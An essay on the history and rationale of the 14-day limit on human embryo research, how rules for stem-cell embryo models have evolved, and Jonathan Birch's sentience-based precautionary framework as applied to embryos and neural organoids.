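# Embryo models and the 14-day rule as a precedent for governing possibly sentient AI

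## How the 14-day limit on embryo research was set and why it is being reconsidered

Under the 14-day rule, scientists must stop growing a human embryo in the laboratory 14 days after fertilisation, or sooner if a band of cells called the primitive streak appears. Official committees proposed the limit in the United States in 1979 and in Britain in 1984, in the years after the first baby conceived through in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was born. The limit then spread through laws and professional guidelines. Chan (2018), in *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule*, found a version of it in almost every country whose regulations expressly permit embryo research.

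Two developments have called the rule into question. Embryologists can now keep embryos alive for about two weeks, so the limit stops work that they might otherwise do. Biologists can also build embryo-like structures from stem cells, which have no fertilisation date from which to count the 14 days. The philosopher Jonathan Birch, in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), uses this history to think about other cases where nobody knows whether something can feel, including lab-grown brain tissue and AI systems. How well the comparison holds depends on what the limit is meant to protect, and the people who set it gave more than one answer.

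A being has moral status when its interests matter for its own sake. Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. Many people think sentience is enough for moral status, but a two-week embryo has no nervous system, so those who want to protect it argue instead that it is a human life, that it could become a person, or that it symbolizes human beginnings. Others think it has no more moral status than any other cluster of cells. Gradualists take a middle position and think an embryo's moral status increases as it develops.

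### The first four weeks

Fertilisation joins egg and sperm into a single cell, which divides into a compact cluster. At first, every cell can form any part of the embryo or its supporting tissues. Within days the cluster becomes a blastocyst, a hollow ball whose outer layer makes much of the placenta. A small mass of cells inside it forms the body and part of the yolk sac. The embryo begins to implant, or burrow into the lining of the uterus, around day six or seven, according to the science briefing in the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025). Implantation takes most of another week.

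At about day 15, the primitive streak forms as a groove in the layer of cells that will become the body. It sets the head-to-tail axis and begins gastrulation, the stage in which one layer of cells becomes three, which form different organs. After the streak appears, an embryo normally can no longer split to produce identical twins. The central nervous system starts to form at around day 22, and the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord, closes during the fourth week. If part of the tube stays open, the child may have spina bifida.

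### Two committees and their reasons

The 14-day limit first appeared in the United States in 1979. The Ethics Advisory Board, which advised the Department of Health, Education and Welfare, accepted research on IVF embryos on condition that nobody sustained one past the stage at which implantation normally ends, which the board put at 14 days. The end of implantation is an odd marker for an embryo in a dish, because that embryo never implants.

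The British government set up its own inquiry in July 1982 under the philosopher Mary Warnock and published the inquiry's report on 18 July 1984 (Hansard, 1984). *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report* (Franklin, 2019) reconstructs the committee's reasoning from its archived papers. The members spent all of 9 November 1983 discussing embryo experiments. They began with a count of the letters received, eight in favour of IVF and 284 against embryo experiments. Their staff had offered three possible cut-offs, at days 5–6 (when implantation begins), days 11–12 (when it ends) and day 14. The staff also warned that such points were "somewhat arbitrary". Most of them reflected how long anyone could then keep an embryo alive, and a technical breakthrough could remove that rationale.

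So the committee needed a point at which something about the embryo itself changes. In an essay for BBVA OpenMind, one member recalled the biologist Anne McLaren, who also sat on the committee, teaching them that the early embryo is a loose collection of undifferentiated cells until, from about day 14, a thickening appears at its centre. The staff papers had meanwhile begun to distinguish "the embryo proper", the few cells that become the fetus, from the larger number that become placenta and membranes. The committee based its argument from individuality on these two points. It argued that before the thickening, called the primitive streak, appears, the cells that will form a body have not separated out as one individual and may yet form two, so there is no definite individual whom research could wrong.

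The argument has weaknesses. Blackshaw and Rodger (2021), in *Why we should not extend the 14-day rule*, point out that the great majority of embryos never twin, so one could argue that an individual is nearly always present well before day 14. The biology is also less clear than it seemed in 1984. Conjoined twins may, very rarely, arise as late as day 21, which would support a later limit. Gonzalo Herranz proposed a rival model in 2013 in which identical twins separate at the first cell division, which would put the limit close to day zero. There is no decisive evidence for either model of twinning.

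Warnock's committee also recorded an argument based on sentience. Jonathan Montgomery, a former chair of the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, explains it in his introduction to the Council's *Discussions concerning the statutory time limit for maintaining human embryos in culture* (2017). A utilitarian, who judges acts by the good and harm they do, might focus on when the central nervous system begins to form, at about 22 or 23 days, or on the later point when an embryo could feel pain, which nobody in 1984 could date. To be safe, the law would set the limit a few days before the chosen point. Counting back from the earlier point gives a limit around day 19 or 20.

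Chan thinks this argument helped to set the limit at 14 days. On Chan's account, the committee subtracted a few days from day 17, when early neural development begins, which gives a figure close to 14. Montgomery goes through the report paragraph by paragraph and finds that the utilitarian argument, which used a figure of 22 or 23 days, was separate from a submission by the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists, which favoured a limit of 17. He finds no explicit statement that sentience supported 14 days, and thinks others supplied that justification later. His reading is more exact. The committee based the limit on individuality, a choice that Birch criticises, and the absence of pain was an added benefit.

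Even individuality mattered less to the limit than the report's neat reasoning suggests. Seven of the committee's sixteen members dissented in some way over embryo research. Chan describes the limit as a policy compromise between people who could not agree on what an embryo is. Chan also stresses that the limit implies only that no identifiable being exists before day 14, and leaves open whether one exists afterwards. Warnock came to regret writing of "respect" for research embryos, remarking that "you cannot respectfully pour something down the sink".

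### The limit in law

Before 1990, British embryo research was subject only to voluntary controls. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 required researchers to obtain a licence from a new regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), and barred the HFEA from licensing anyone to keep or use an embryo after the primitive streak has appeared. Because people could dispute when the streak has appeared, Parliament also set a time limit. The Act treats the streak as having appeared no later than the end of a 14-day period, which starts on the day the process of creating the embryo began and excludes any time in storage. An embryo must therefore be removed from culture at 14 days even if no streak has formed, and sooner if one forms early.

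Montgomery's introduction to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics volume describes what a fixed limit does, whichever day is chosen. The limit separates projects that the HFEA may judge on their merits from those it must refuse, however valuable the results might be. Only Parliament can change it. In 1990 it also narrowed the debate, because when members raised the fear of sentient beings becoming research subjects, ministers could reply that the bill did not allow this. Legislators with incompatible views of the embryo could still vote for the same number, provided that it did not look random, which probably explains much of why the limit has lasted.

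Other countries adopted the 14-day limit in different forms. The United States never put it into a general statute. The limit appears in guidelines instead, and federal funding has separate rules.

The 14-day limit was also easy to obey. When the committees met, nobody could keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than five or six days, and by the mid-2010s the practical maximum was still seven to nine. In their background paper in the Nuffield Council on Bioethics volume, Charlotte Elves and Sheelagh McGuinness ask whether the compromise was only ever acceptable because nobody was able to breach it.

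### The 2016 experiments

In 2016 two teams grew human embryos in the laboratory up to the 14-day limit. Alessia Deglincerti and colleagues at Rockefeller University in New York published their results in *Nature*, and Marta Shahbazi and colleagues at the University of Cambridge published theirs in *Nature Cell Biology*. Both teams had found conditions in which an embryo would attach to a dish and keep developing past the point at which it would normally implant, without any maternal tissue. The inner cells formed a two-layered disc, a cavity opened beside it, and the supporting tissues began to specialise. Biologists had assumed that much of this depended on signals from the uterus.

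Accounts of how long the embryos developed range from 12 or 13 days to the full 14. Both teams ended their experiments because of the rule, which the Cambridge group followed under the 1990 Act and the Rockefeller group under American guidelines.

Evidence reviews for the Nuffield Council on Bioethics found no study of a human embryo cultured past day 14, even in jurisdictions that might allow it. Monkey embryos have been cultured to about day 27, which makes longer culture of human embryos plausible, though monkey and human embryos implant differently and the human embryos cultured in 2016 did not reproduce every feature of normal development. The staff warning of 1983 had still come true, and within months of the 2016 experiments the Nuffield Council held a workshop on whether to reconsider the limit.

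### The proposal for 28 days and the objections to it

The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) made the first formal change. Its guidelines set international norms but have no legal force, and they had prohibited culturing human embryos beyond 14 days. In 2021 the society removed that prohibition without setting a new limit, and allowed case-by-case review where the law permits such work and the public broadly supports it.

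*Human embryo research*, by Alejandro De Los Angeles and colleagues (*Nature*, 2025), sets out how to move towards a 28-day limit, arguing that the present rule holds back work that could transform the field. The ethics briefing in the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025) lays out the wider case for an extension. Researchers can study embryos in culture before day 14, and tissue donated after a miscarriage or termination from about day 28. Embryologists call the two weeks in between the black box. During this period gastrulation occurs and organs begin to form, so studying it might explain some miscarriages, make IVF safer and more successful, and help doctors to prevent or treat heart defects and spina bifida. The Council presents these benefits as hypothetical, and asks whether live embryos are the only way to get them.

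This reason differs in kind from Warnock's. Day 28 is proposed because another source of evidence begins there, not because anyone thinks the embryo's standing changes on that day. By then the primitive streak has formed, nearly all twinning is over, and the first signs of a nervous system have appeared, so none of the arguments that the committee recorded in 1984 would lead to a 28-day limit. Pain is a weaker objection to the extension. Blackshaw and Rodger, who oppose it, do not suggest that an embryo feels anything at 22 days. The earliest estimate they cite for any experience of pain is 12 weeks, compared with an older figure of 24 weeks. A 28-day limit would give up Warnock's margin of certainty but would still fall many weeks before the 12-week estimate.

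Blackshaw and Rodger, replying to Sophia McCully's own 2021 case for a 28-day limit, worry mainly about trust. Opponents of the original law predicted that 14 days would be the first step down a slippery slope, and an extension would prove them right. Warnock took this concern seriously, and in 2017 she argued against moving the limit for the time being. She noted that the question of extending it had come up only once scientists were able to exceed it, which made the critics' case more plausible. Blackshaw and Rodger add that researchers had hardly begun to use the period from day 7 to day 14, and that embryos in a dish may become a poor guide to embryos in the womb.

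They also object that if McCully's argument shows research at 28 days to be harmless, it shows the same for research at 20 weeks. The argument relies on an idea McCully borrowed from the philosopher Elselijn Kingma, that a research embryo too old to implant has no potential to become a person.

Chan responds to the slippery slope argument by comparing a limit to a fence, where people can stop and examine the ground ahead before deciding whether to move it. Moving it once, after deliberation, does not commit them to moving it again. Some people also saw votes for women as a slippery slope. Chan's argument is a fair reply to the claim that one extension must lead to another, but it does less to address Warnock's worry about how the timing would look to a public that had accepted a firm promise. As a cautious middle course, some advocates of extension would move the limit two or three days at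 a time, and only after wide public consultation.

### The British review and the law as it stands

Whether changing the limit would reduce public trust is partly an empirical question, and Britain has started to gather evidence. The Babraham Institute (2023) published the findings of a dialogue in which 70 people, broadly reflective of the UK population, spent more than 15 hours discussing the subject with scientists, ethicists and others. BBC Science Focus reported that most of them supported some extension or modification of the rule, provided that it came with robust regulation and respect for the embryo. This is only modest evidence against the prediction of a backlash, because the group was small, it had far more contact with researchers than most voters ever will, and the dialogue was part of a scientific programme to advance the study of human development.

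The Nuffield Council began a larger review in early 2025. It brought more than 100 people together in a Citizens' Summit and held separate conversations in communities that such exercises often miss. The results so far give little detail. The minutes in the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *14-day rule for Human Embryo Research Public Dialogue Oversight Group Meeting 5* (2026) record "strong alignment in values and principles" between the Summit and the community conversations, without naming the values. At the same meeting, in April 2026, the project's advisers asked that the final report include views in favour of a lower limit and of no limit.

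In *Science, ethics and the 14-day rule for human embryo research*, Devaney (2025), chair of the review's working group, expected that report in mid-2026. The Council later postponed it to the autumn. By early December, neither the report nor the dialogue's findings had come out.

British law still prohibits growing a human embryo past 14 days or the appearance of the primitive streak, whichever comes first. Anyone who does so faces up to ten years in prison, a fine, or both. Most other jurisdictions that allow embryo research keep the same limit. The HFEA has recommended a longer one, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, but it cannot license research past the current limit unless Parliament changes the law.

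## Embryo models and the rules written for them

A stem-cell-based embryo model (SCBEM) is a three-dimensional structure that biologists grow from stem cells, without fertilisation, to imitate part or all of an early embryo. Newspapers often call these models synthetic embryos, although their cells are ordinary living cells. Biologists can make the models in large numbers, whereas donated IVF embryos are scarce. They can also grow models from the cells of a patient with a genetic disease to see where development goes wrong. The people who wrote the 14-day rule had fertilised eggs in mind, and the rule fits the models badly.

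### Making a model

Every embryo model starts from pluripotent stem cells, which can turn into any type of cell in the body. Biologists take them from early embryos or make them by reprogramming adult cells. When enough of these cells come together in the right chemical conditions, they sort themselves into layers and cavities like those of an embryo.

*Human stem cell-based embryo models*, a white paper by Martinez Arias, Rivron and colleagues (2026), describes two kinds of model that laboratories can now make reliably. Blastoids imitate a blastocyst of about day five or six. They contain all three of its cell types, but too few of the cells that would line the yolk sac. Gastruloids imitate gastrulation, from about day 14 to day 21, and lack the supporting tissues.

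Models of the whole embryo after implantation are harder to make. *Complete human day 14 post-implantation embryo models from naive ES cells* (Oldak, Wildschutz and colleagues, 2023) describes models made from human embryonic stem cells in a "naive" state, in which they can still form the placenta and yolk sac as well as the body. The team left one batch of cells untreated and used chemical signals to push a second towards the yolk sac and its neighbouring tissue, and a third towards the placenta. They then combined the batches in clumps of 120 cells, using three times as many placenta-type cells as cells of each other kind. Successful clumps formed a two-layered disc, an amniotic cavity, a yolk sac and an outer placental layer, and resembled an embryo of 13 or 14 days. The team's earlier mouse models had needed genetically modified cells, but the human models did not.

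These models contained nearly all the tissues known at that stage, but models like them have not developed much further. Martinez Arias and colleagues report that whole-embryo models from human cells form only rarely, vary in shape and have not reliably got past the very start of gastrulation. Mouse models have reached the equivalent of day 8.5, when a mouse embryo has a beating heart and the beginnings of a brain, though the models have structural defects.

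Models of part of a human embryo can imitate later stages. In *Modelling co-development between the somites and neural tube in human trunk-like structures*, Makwana, Tilley and colleagues (2025) grew a neural tube alongside somites, the blocks of tissue that become vertebrae and muscle. The cells resembled those of an embryo at 28 to 35 days. The structures had no notochord, a rod of tissue that normally signals to nearby tissue which side is the front. Both tissues therefore developed only the features of the back side until the researchers supplied the signal chemically.

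### Why counting days fails

An embryo model has no fertilisation from which to count 14 days. A regulator could start counting when the researcher puts the stem cells together, but the number of days would be a poor guide to what is in the dish. Oldak's model skips the blastocyst and starts at roughly the stage when an embryo implants, so from the outset it is more developed than its day count suggests. *Morally relevant features warranting ethical oversight in human stem cell-based embryo models* (Moris, Martinez Arias and colleagues, 2026) adds that models do not develop at a predictable pace, and that a partial model may have some of the tissues of an embryo of a given age and none of the others. A model of a trunk without a head, for example, has no clear embryonic age.

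The primitive streak, the law's other marker, does not solve the problem. *Addressing the ethical issues raised by synthetic human entities with embryo-like features* (Aach, Lunshof and colleagues, 2017) discusses an experiment in which flat colonies of human stem cells, confined to small discs, produced a ring-shaped streak, though they were plainly not embryos. The paper also describes how an engineer might print the three cell layers of a later embryo directly into place. Such a structure could grow nervous tissue without ever forming a streak, so a rule that stops research when the streak appears would never apply to it.

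Another approach would be to ignore age and ask whether the model could become a baby. The direct test is to transfer it to a uterus, which the ISSCR's guidelines prohibit for any human model. In animal tests, mouse and primate blastoids have so far not led to a successful implantation, but that may reflect the quality of present models more than any permanent limit. Researchers can also compare a human model with a real embryo in the laboratory, but only up to day 14 because, as Aach and colleagues note, the rule forbids growing the embryo any longer.

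### Limits tied to what matters

Aach's group at Harvard Medical School had encountered the problem itself. In 2011 it removed the cells from mouse embryos and injected human stem cells into the remaining scaffolds, hoping to grow many tissues at once. The researchers realised that, if this worked, a human heart might begin to nourish a primitive human brain. They consulted their oversight committee, which found that the experiment broke no existing guideline. The researchers eventually stopped, largely because they could not get enough nutrients into the scaffold.

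They compare the 14-day rule to a stop sign on a highway. A natural embryo follows a single route and has to pass the sign, but an engineered structure can bypass it. They would instead set a limit at each feature that gives a being moral status, however a structure comes to develop it. If the worry is pain, the limit should be the appearance of the nerve tissue and activity that pain requires.

Setting these limits would take three steps. Researchers and ethicists would first list the features that people with different moral views think important in an embryo, such as sentience, a heartbeat or a human shape. They would then work out which of these still matter in a model, including in combinations that nature never produces, such as a beating heart with a brain incapable of pain. Finally, biologists would identify the tissue behind each feature. A limit could include a safety margin, for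 example by requiring that at least two of the types of neuron in the pain pathway be missing or inactive, so that one could appear by accident without causing pain.

The paper treats the prevention of pain as the main reason for the 14-day limit, a stronger claim than Montgomery's reading of the Warnock report supports. Its argument still holds, because the primitive streak is a useful warning only in something that develops in the usual order, whether the streak stands for individuality or for the approach of a nervous system. The more serious difficulty is putting a limit based on pain into practice. Such a limit requires a theory of which tissues produce pain, whereas anyone with a microscope and some training can look for a streak and, as Warnock remarked, "everyone can count to 14". Aach's group acknowledges that biologists are still uncertain about the pain pathways in embryos.

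In *An ethical framework for human embryology with embryo models*, Rivron, Martinez Arias and colleagues (2023) propose that the law define an embryo by its potential, as a group of human cells that could form a fetus when combined with anything that performs the functions of the placenta and uterus. A model would gain similar protection once it passed certain "tipping points". Holm (2025), in *Human Stem Cell-Based Embryo Models in Implantation Research*, describes two kinds of evidence for these. One is that the human model develops in the laboratory as an embryo does, and the other is that similar animal models have produced live, fertile animals. Researchers were not close to either in 2023, when Rivron told the biotechnology magazine GEN that no animal model had ever formed a newborn.

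Holm thinks both kinds of evidence could arrive too late. By the time researchers see a model developing exactly like an embryo, they have already made the thing the rule was supposed to prevent or protect. Animal evidence gives advance warning only if animal models always improve before human ones, and there is no obvious reason they must. Holm also asks how much a researcher can change a model before it counts as a new one that needs testing again. Replacing its placental cells with those of a real embryo, for instance, might transform its potential. These objections seem right to me about timing, but they count more against using tipping points as the only safeguard than against using them to decide when a model deserves an embryo's protection.

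### The ISSCR's rules of 2021 and 2025

The ISSCR first classified embryo models by the tissues they contained. Its 2021 guidelines defined a model as "integrated" if it had the relevant supporting tissues as well as the cells that form the body, and required a specialised committee to approve research on such models. Researchers only had to report work on "non-integrated" models, which normally needed no further review. The ISSCR reasoned that a model without placenta-forming cells could not implant and so could not develop very far.

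Within four years the distinction between integrated and non-integrated models had stopped working. *Stem cell-based embryo models* (Clark, Cook-Andersen et al., 2025), the report of an ISSCR working group, describes models that became highly organised without placental cells. Even gastruloids could form complex embryonic structures if researchers added the chemical signals that the missing tissues would have sent. A model could therefore count as non-integrated and still develop the features that had prompted concern.

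The group recommended dropping the distinction, and the ISSCR (2025) updated its guidelines that August. Every three-dimensional human embryo model now needs specialised review in proportion to its complexity. Researchers must give a scientific rationale, explain why a simpler model would not do, and set an endpoint tied to a developmental milestone, so each project now has its own limit in place of the day count. They report to the committee as the work proceeds and need its approval to go further. Flat colonies and organoids that model a single organ, including the brain, remain exempt from specialised review.

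The update also prohibited ectogenesis, which means growing a model to viability in an artificial system outside the body. Clark and colleagues wanted the ban to cover reproductive, research and commercial projects because some groups, including commercial ones, had raised the possibility of trying it. Together with the older ban on transfer to a uterus, it rules out any attempt to turn a model, however good, into a baby.

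A commentary in BioNews, a British publication on fertility and genetics, argues that the ISSCR dropped an ethical distinction because of a biological mistake. The term "integrated" was meant to identify models that might become sentient or viable. If some models were misclassified, the ISSCR should have reclassified them, as zoologists did with whales without abolishing the distinction between fish and mammals. The commentary considers complexity a poor substitute, since a very complex structure may have no prospect of feeling anything. One committee might approve a gastruloid because it has no such prospect, while another might reject an almost identical one because it is complex.

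The commentary is persuasive about complexity, but less so about the old labels, which relied on particular tissues that turned out to be a bad guide. Lewis and Holm (2026), in *Human stem cell-based embryo models and the 2025 ISSCR Guidelines*, consider the new scheme clearer but find that it does not connect its limits to the ethical principles at the front of the document. They also point out a loophole. A laboratory could develop the parts of a model under separate projects, none of which obviously leads to an embryo model, and so delay review until it combines them.

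Moris and colleagues try to supply the missing ethical content. They would have committees consider a model's developmental stage, how far its organs work together, its potential to reach fetal stages, its capacity to form neural circuits, and any features likely to trouble the public, such as a beating heart, fingers or the beginnings of a face. They also say researchers should use the model with the fewest of these features that can still answer their question. These considerations give committees better questions than "how complex is it?", but none of the features is a cut-off, so two committees could still weigh them differently.

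Their proposal also covers ways researchers might try to avoid the problem, such as growing an advanced model in anaesthetic or giving it a genetic "kill switch" to stop it developing. Moris and colleagues warn that these measures could raise a new question about the status of something whose capacities are suppressed rather than absent.

### Britain and Australia

National laws differ over whether an embryo model is an embryo. The British Act defines an embryo as "a live human embryo", a circular definition that Holm finds unclear when applied to models. The Progress Educational Trust, a charity that works on fertility and genetics, says that in practice the 14-day and primitive streak limits do not directly constrain models. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Human stem cell-based embryo models* (2024) found no British legal framework specifically for this research.

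In 2024, the Trust and the research network Cambridge Reproduction published a voluntary code that partly fills the gap. It dropped the integrated and non-integrated labels before the ISSCR did, and proposed a national oversight committee and a register of projects. When the ISSCR updated its guidelines a year later, BioNews reported that supporters were still seeking money for the committee and the register.

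Australian law is much broader. Its definition of an embryo includes an entity with a human genome that arises by any process that starts organised development, if it has the potential to reach the primitive streak stage. The Australian regulator therefore treats blastoids as embryos, and researchers need a licence to make them. In the UK, a voluntary code covers the same structures. The Australian approach protects against models that come to resemble embryos closely, but it still depends on the streak and on a judgement of potential, so it might miss a model designed to bypass the streak.

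### Whether a good enough model has an embryo's moral status

Gyngell and colleagues argue that no intrinsic difference between embryos and models would justify giving embryos a higher moral status. They consider recommending models as the morally better choice an obfuscation. De Graeff and de Proost (2025), in *On the moral (in)equivalence of human embryos and stem cell-derived embryo models*, reply that models are too varied for any general claim of equivalence, and that they differ in their potential to develop. They add that an embryo can have value through its relationships, symbolism or usefulness, as well as a moral status of its own.

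Sakr, in *When embryo-likeness has moral consequences*, accepts that embryo models vary but thinks this does little to settle their moral status. If a model has the organised development that people take to matter in an embryo, it has the same moral status, and if it lacks that development, the question does not arise. Symbolic value and usefulness may be reasons to regulate embryos and models differently, but they cannot show that one matters less for its own sake. Sakr also suspects that people find the word "model" reassuring because the structures are so useful.

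Sakr's conditional claim is hard to resist. Someone who protects embryos for their potential would have to protect a model with the same potential, and Hank Greely, a law professor at Stanford, told Quanta Magazine (2023) much the same about models that seem capable of producing babies. But parity does not determine how much protection either one deserves. A person who thinks a two-week embryo is morally like any other cluster of cells can accept Sakr's argument and still think neither needs much. People also disagree about what to do under uncertainty. Another BioNews commentary, from 2023, argues that nobody should create models whose status is in doubt, and that any which already exist should get the benefit of that doubt. That rule would stop a lot of research because of a possibility that many people reject.

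### A limit based on sentience

In January 2026, De Los Angeles, Bayne and colleagues proposed a fixed limit that does not require agreement about embryos. Their single principle, set out in *A two-tier framework for responsible research on human embryo models*, is that no model should ever become capable of sentience, which they define as "the ability to experience sensory inputs, such as pain". De Los Angeles had also led the 28-day proposal for embryos, and the paper's contributors include Jeantine Lunshof, one of Aach's co-authors.

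Two tiers put the principle into practice:

| Tier | How far research may go | Approximate equivalent age |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Until the neural tube closes, or until a set number of somites and limb buds have both appeared | Day 28 |
| 2 | Further development, under stricter oversight | Day 56 |

Researchers can see the markers for Tier 1. In an embryo, the neural tube finishes closing at around day 26, with about 25 pairs of somites beside it, according to *Dual-patterned pluripotent stem cells self-organize into a human embryo model*. Alternative markers help with partial models, because a model without a neural tube might still grow somites and limb buds. They also mean that a trunk with a closed neural tube would reach the limit even without a brain, so Tier 1 is stricter than the principle alone requires. Day 56 is harder to apply, because an equivalent age is meaningful only for a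 model whose development matches an embryo's.

The framework's definition of sentience is broader than Birch's, which covers only experiences that feel good or bad. A structure that experienced light or touch but felt neither as good or bad would count as sentient for De Los Angeles and colleagues but not for Birch. The broader definition makes their principle more cautious but its timing harder to defend. They place day 56 well before the earliest debated threshold of sentience. For pain the margin is clear, since even the 12-week estimate falls well after day 56.

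Moris and colleagues report, however, that basic sensitivity to touch is present at around eight weeks (day 56). This may well be a reflex without any experience. But under a definition that includes any sensory experience, sentience can be ruled out at this stage only if the response is such a reflex, and nobody knows the minimum biological machinery that sensory experience requires. Moris and colleagues recommend that researchers state in advance whether a model could form neural circuits, and that they take active steps to stop well short of pain or consciousness. For a model that grows nerves and brain tissue out of their usual order, that check would be a better safeguard than a limit based on its equivalent embryonic age.

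## What Birch draws from the embryo case for organoids and AI

A committee that wants to stop research short of sentience has to act before anyone knows what sentience requires. Birch finds the same difficulty throughout *The Edge of Sentience*, which also covers brain-injured patients and animals. He asks when the evidence is strong enough that ignoring the possibility of sentience would be irresponsible, and who should then decide what to do. He does not try to settle which beings or systems can feel.

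### Candidates, precautions and panels

Birch calls a system a sentience candidate if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that policymakers could not responsibly ignore, and is rich enough for people to identify risks to the system's welfare and design precautions. He calls a system that falls short an investigation priority if further research might make it a candidate and human activity affects it. He counts octopuses and adult insects as candidates, and spiders as investigation priorities.

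He builds three principles on these categories. First, people should not cause gratuitous suffering, meaning suffering that comes from an indefensible activity or from a defensible one without proportionate precautions. Second, anyone whose decisions put a sentience candidate at risk is negligent or reckless if they do not consider which precautions would be proportionate. Third, societies should judge proportionality through informed, inclusive democratic processes, because it depends on values as well as science.

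His example of such a process is a citizens' panel of at least 150 people, who would hear evidence together and then deliberate in groups of 10 to 25. They would ask whether a precaution is permissible in principle, adequate to the risk, no more burdensome than reasonably necessary, and consistent with how society treats similar risks. The panel could also recruit members to speak for those who cannot speak for themselves, including future AI systems.

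### Birch's reading of the Warnock report

By this standard the 14-day rule was a poor piece of policymaking. Birch reconstructs the Warnock committee's argument from individuality in four steps:

1. An embryo has moral status if and only if it could be the first stage of an individual human being.
2. When an embryo splits into identical twins, neither twin existed before the split.
3. Individuals always begin at the same stage of development, whether or not the embryo splits.
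4. Therefore an embryo has moral status if and only if it has passed the last stage at which twinning can happen.

The conclusion follows from the premises. If twins begin when the embryo splits, which can happen as late as day 14, then by the third premise everyone begins at about day 14. But Birch finds all three premises dubious. Moral status need not depend on being the first stage of a human individual. Both twins could have existed from conception and shared the same cells for a while. And an embryo that never splits could be an individual earlier than one that does.

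His fourth step is stronger than anything the committee claimed. According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, the committee was clear that an embryo does not suddenly acquire moral status at 14 days. Birch's objections to the second and third steps still count against the weaker claim that no definite individual exists before the primitive streak.

Birch doubts that the argument persuaded even the committee. He suspects that most members found 14 days an acceptable strategic compromise and then looked for a principle to justify it. He hopes instead for an overlapping consensus, in which people with different values all accept a principle for their own reasons. He admits that a compromise lasting forty years is awkward for his view that a consensus is more stable. He thinks the rule lasted because it looked strict but didn't prevent scientists from doing anything they were yet able to do,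 and that calls to extend it grew once they reached the limit in 2016.

Events since then partly support this explanation. The ISSCR dropped its prohibition within five years, as Birch would expect, but British law and most other national laws have kept the limit for a decade after it began to stop experiments. The room it gave scientists to work therefore cannot be the only reason the compromise lasted.

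Birch also warns against extending the limit in small steps. Each step might be too minor to attract much public attention, yet together they could add up to a change that society would have rejected if it had been proposed all at once. He thinks this could happen without anyone planning it. The warning applies to the proposal to move the limit two or three days at a time, even with consultation at each step, unless the public can also debate where the steps are leading.

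### Where a limit based on sentience would fall

The committee gave a figure of 22 or 23 days for people concerned mainly with pain, and Birch thinks even that is too cautious. At that stage the neural tube is only starting to close, and the embryo has no brainstem. Scientists broadly agree that a spinal cord alone cannot support sentience, and doctors rely on that agreement when they take organs from brain-dead donors whose spinal cords may still work. To be consistent, we have to apply the same judgement to embryos.

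Birch's own threshold is about 12 weeks, and it owes much to the fetal pain researcher Stuart Derbyshire. In the 1990s Derbyshire rejected the idea of fetal pain altogether, and in 2010 he served on a working group of the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists which concluded that a fetus cannot feel pain before 24 weeks. In 2020, however, he and John Bockmann argued that pain might be possible from 12 weeks, when nerve fibres from the thalamus first reach the subplate, a forerunner of the cortex. Birch adopts the earliest credible estimate as a matter of policy. The 2010 group had reasoned that pain before 24 weeks was impossible because most neuroscientists thought pain required the cortex, and Birch objects that the minority view could still be right.

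Comparing this threshold with the proposed limits on embryo research requires counting from the same day. Birch gives Derbyshire and Bockmann's estimate in weeks of gestation, which doctors usually count from the last menstrual period, about two weeks before fertilisation. Twelve weeks of gestation is therefore about 70 days after fertilisation. The other figures already start from fertilisation, or from the equivalent point for an embryo model.

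| Point | Days after fertilisation | Multiple of the current limit |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day rule | 14 | 1 |
| First beginnings of the central nervous system, in the Warnock report | 22–23 | 1.6 |
| Proposed extension for embryos | 28 | 2 |
| End of the second tier for embryo models | 56 | 4 |
| Birch's threshold for sentience candidates | about 70 | 5 |

A 28-day limit would leave six weeks before Birch's threshold at day 70. A 56-day limit would leave two weeks, although comparing eight weeks directly with twelve suggests four. *The 14 Day Embryo Rule* proposes at least an interim ban on research past five weeks after fertilisation (day 35), halfway to the threshold.

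Under Birch's Proposal 11, a much later limit would still be proportionate if the main purpose of the limit were to prevent research on sentience candidates, but he does not recommend one. Many people object to embryo research because they believe all human life is sacred, whether or not it can feel, and Birch considers this a reasonable view that deserves a fair hearing. He wants an inclusive debate about the limit, and thinks anyone defending 14 days has to rely on values other than preventing suffering.

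### Neural organoids

A neural organoid is organised neural tissue that biologists grow from stem cells to model part of the brain. Julian Koplin and Julian Savulescu proposed regulating organoids by comparison with fetuses. They were reasonably confident that an organoid is not conscious until it resembles the brain of a 20-week fetus, and saw no need for extra rules before that stage.

Birch calls this comparison with fetuses a "false start". He and Browning first made the objection in *Neural Organoids and the Precautionary Principle* (2021). Nobody knows when a fetus becomes sentient, so the comparison replaces one severe uncertainty with another. Lowering the benchmark to 12 weeks would not help. Birch and Browning would look directly for signs of sentience in organoids, and they hope the findings might eventually improve policy on fetuses.

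An experiment by Trujillo and colleagues shows another problem with fetal age. As Birch describes it, they kept cortical organoids alive for ten months and recorded their electrical activity weekly. Long quiet periods alternated with short bursts of synchronised firing, which became stronger and more frequent over time. The researchers then took a statistical model that estimated the age of preterm babies from their brain waves and applied it to the organoids. For organoids older than 25 weeks, its estimates were better than chance and correlated moderately with their true age.

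Birch found this alarming, though he stresses that it does not make the organoids equivalent to a baby's brain. They were tiny and had no brainstem or blood vessels. A benchmark based on fetal age is hard to apply to tissue whose activity partly resembles a preterm baby's but whose anatomy is unlike that of any fetus. Embryo models raise the same difficulty when they develop some tissues without others.

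Birch proposes a "brainstem rule" for organoids. Some scientists think the midbrain, at the top of the brainstem, is sufficient for sentience. Others think sentience depends on the cortex and that the brainstem switches it on, much as a power cable lets a computer run. Both groups agree that a human brain without a working midbrain is not sentient, so under the rule an isolated piece of cortex is not a sentience candidate. If an organoid develops a working brainstem or is connected to one, and that brainstem regulates arousal and produces sleep-wake cycles, Birch would treat the organoid as a candidate, however small it is. An artificial substitute for the brainstem would count too.

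This is a sufficient condition, and Birch leaves open that an organoid might become a candidate in some other way. The broader test he proposed with Browning in 2021 covered any structure that is sufficient for conscious experience according to a credible theory. Their examples included a thalamus or a cortical subplate as well as a midbrain.

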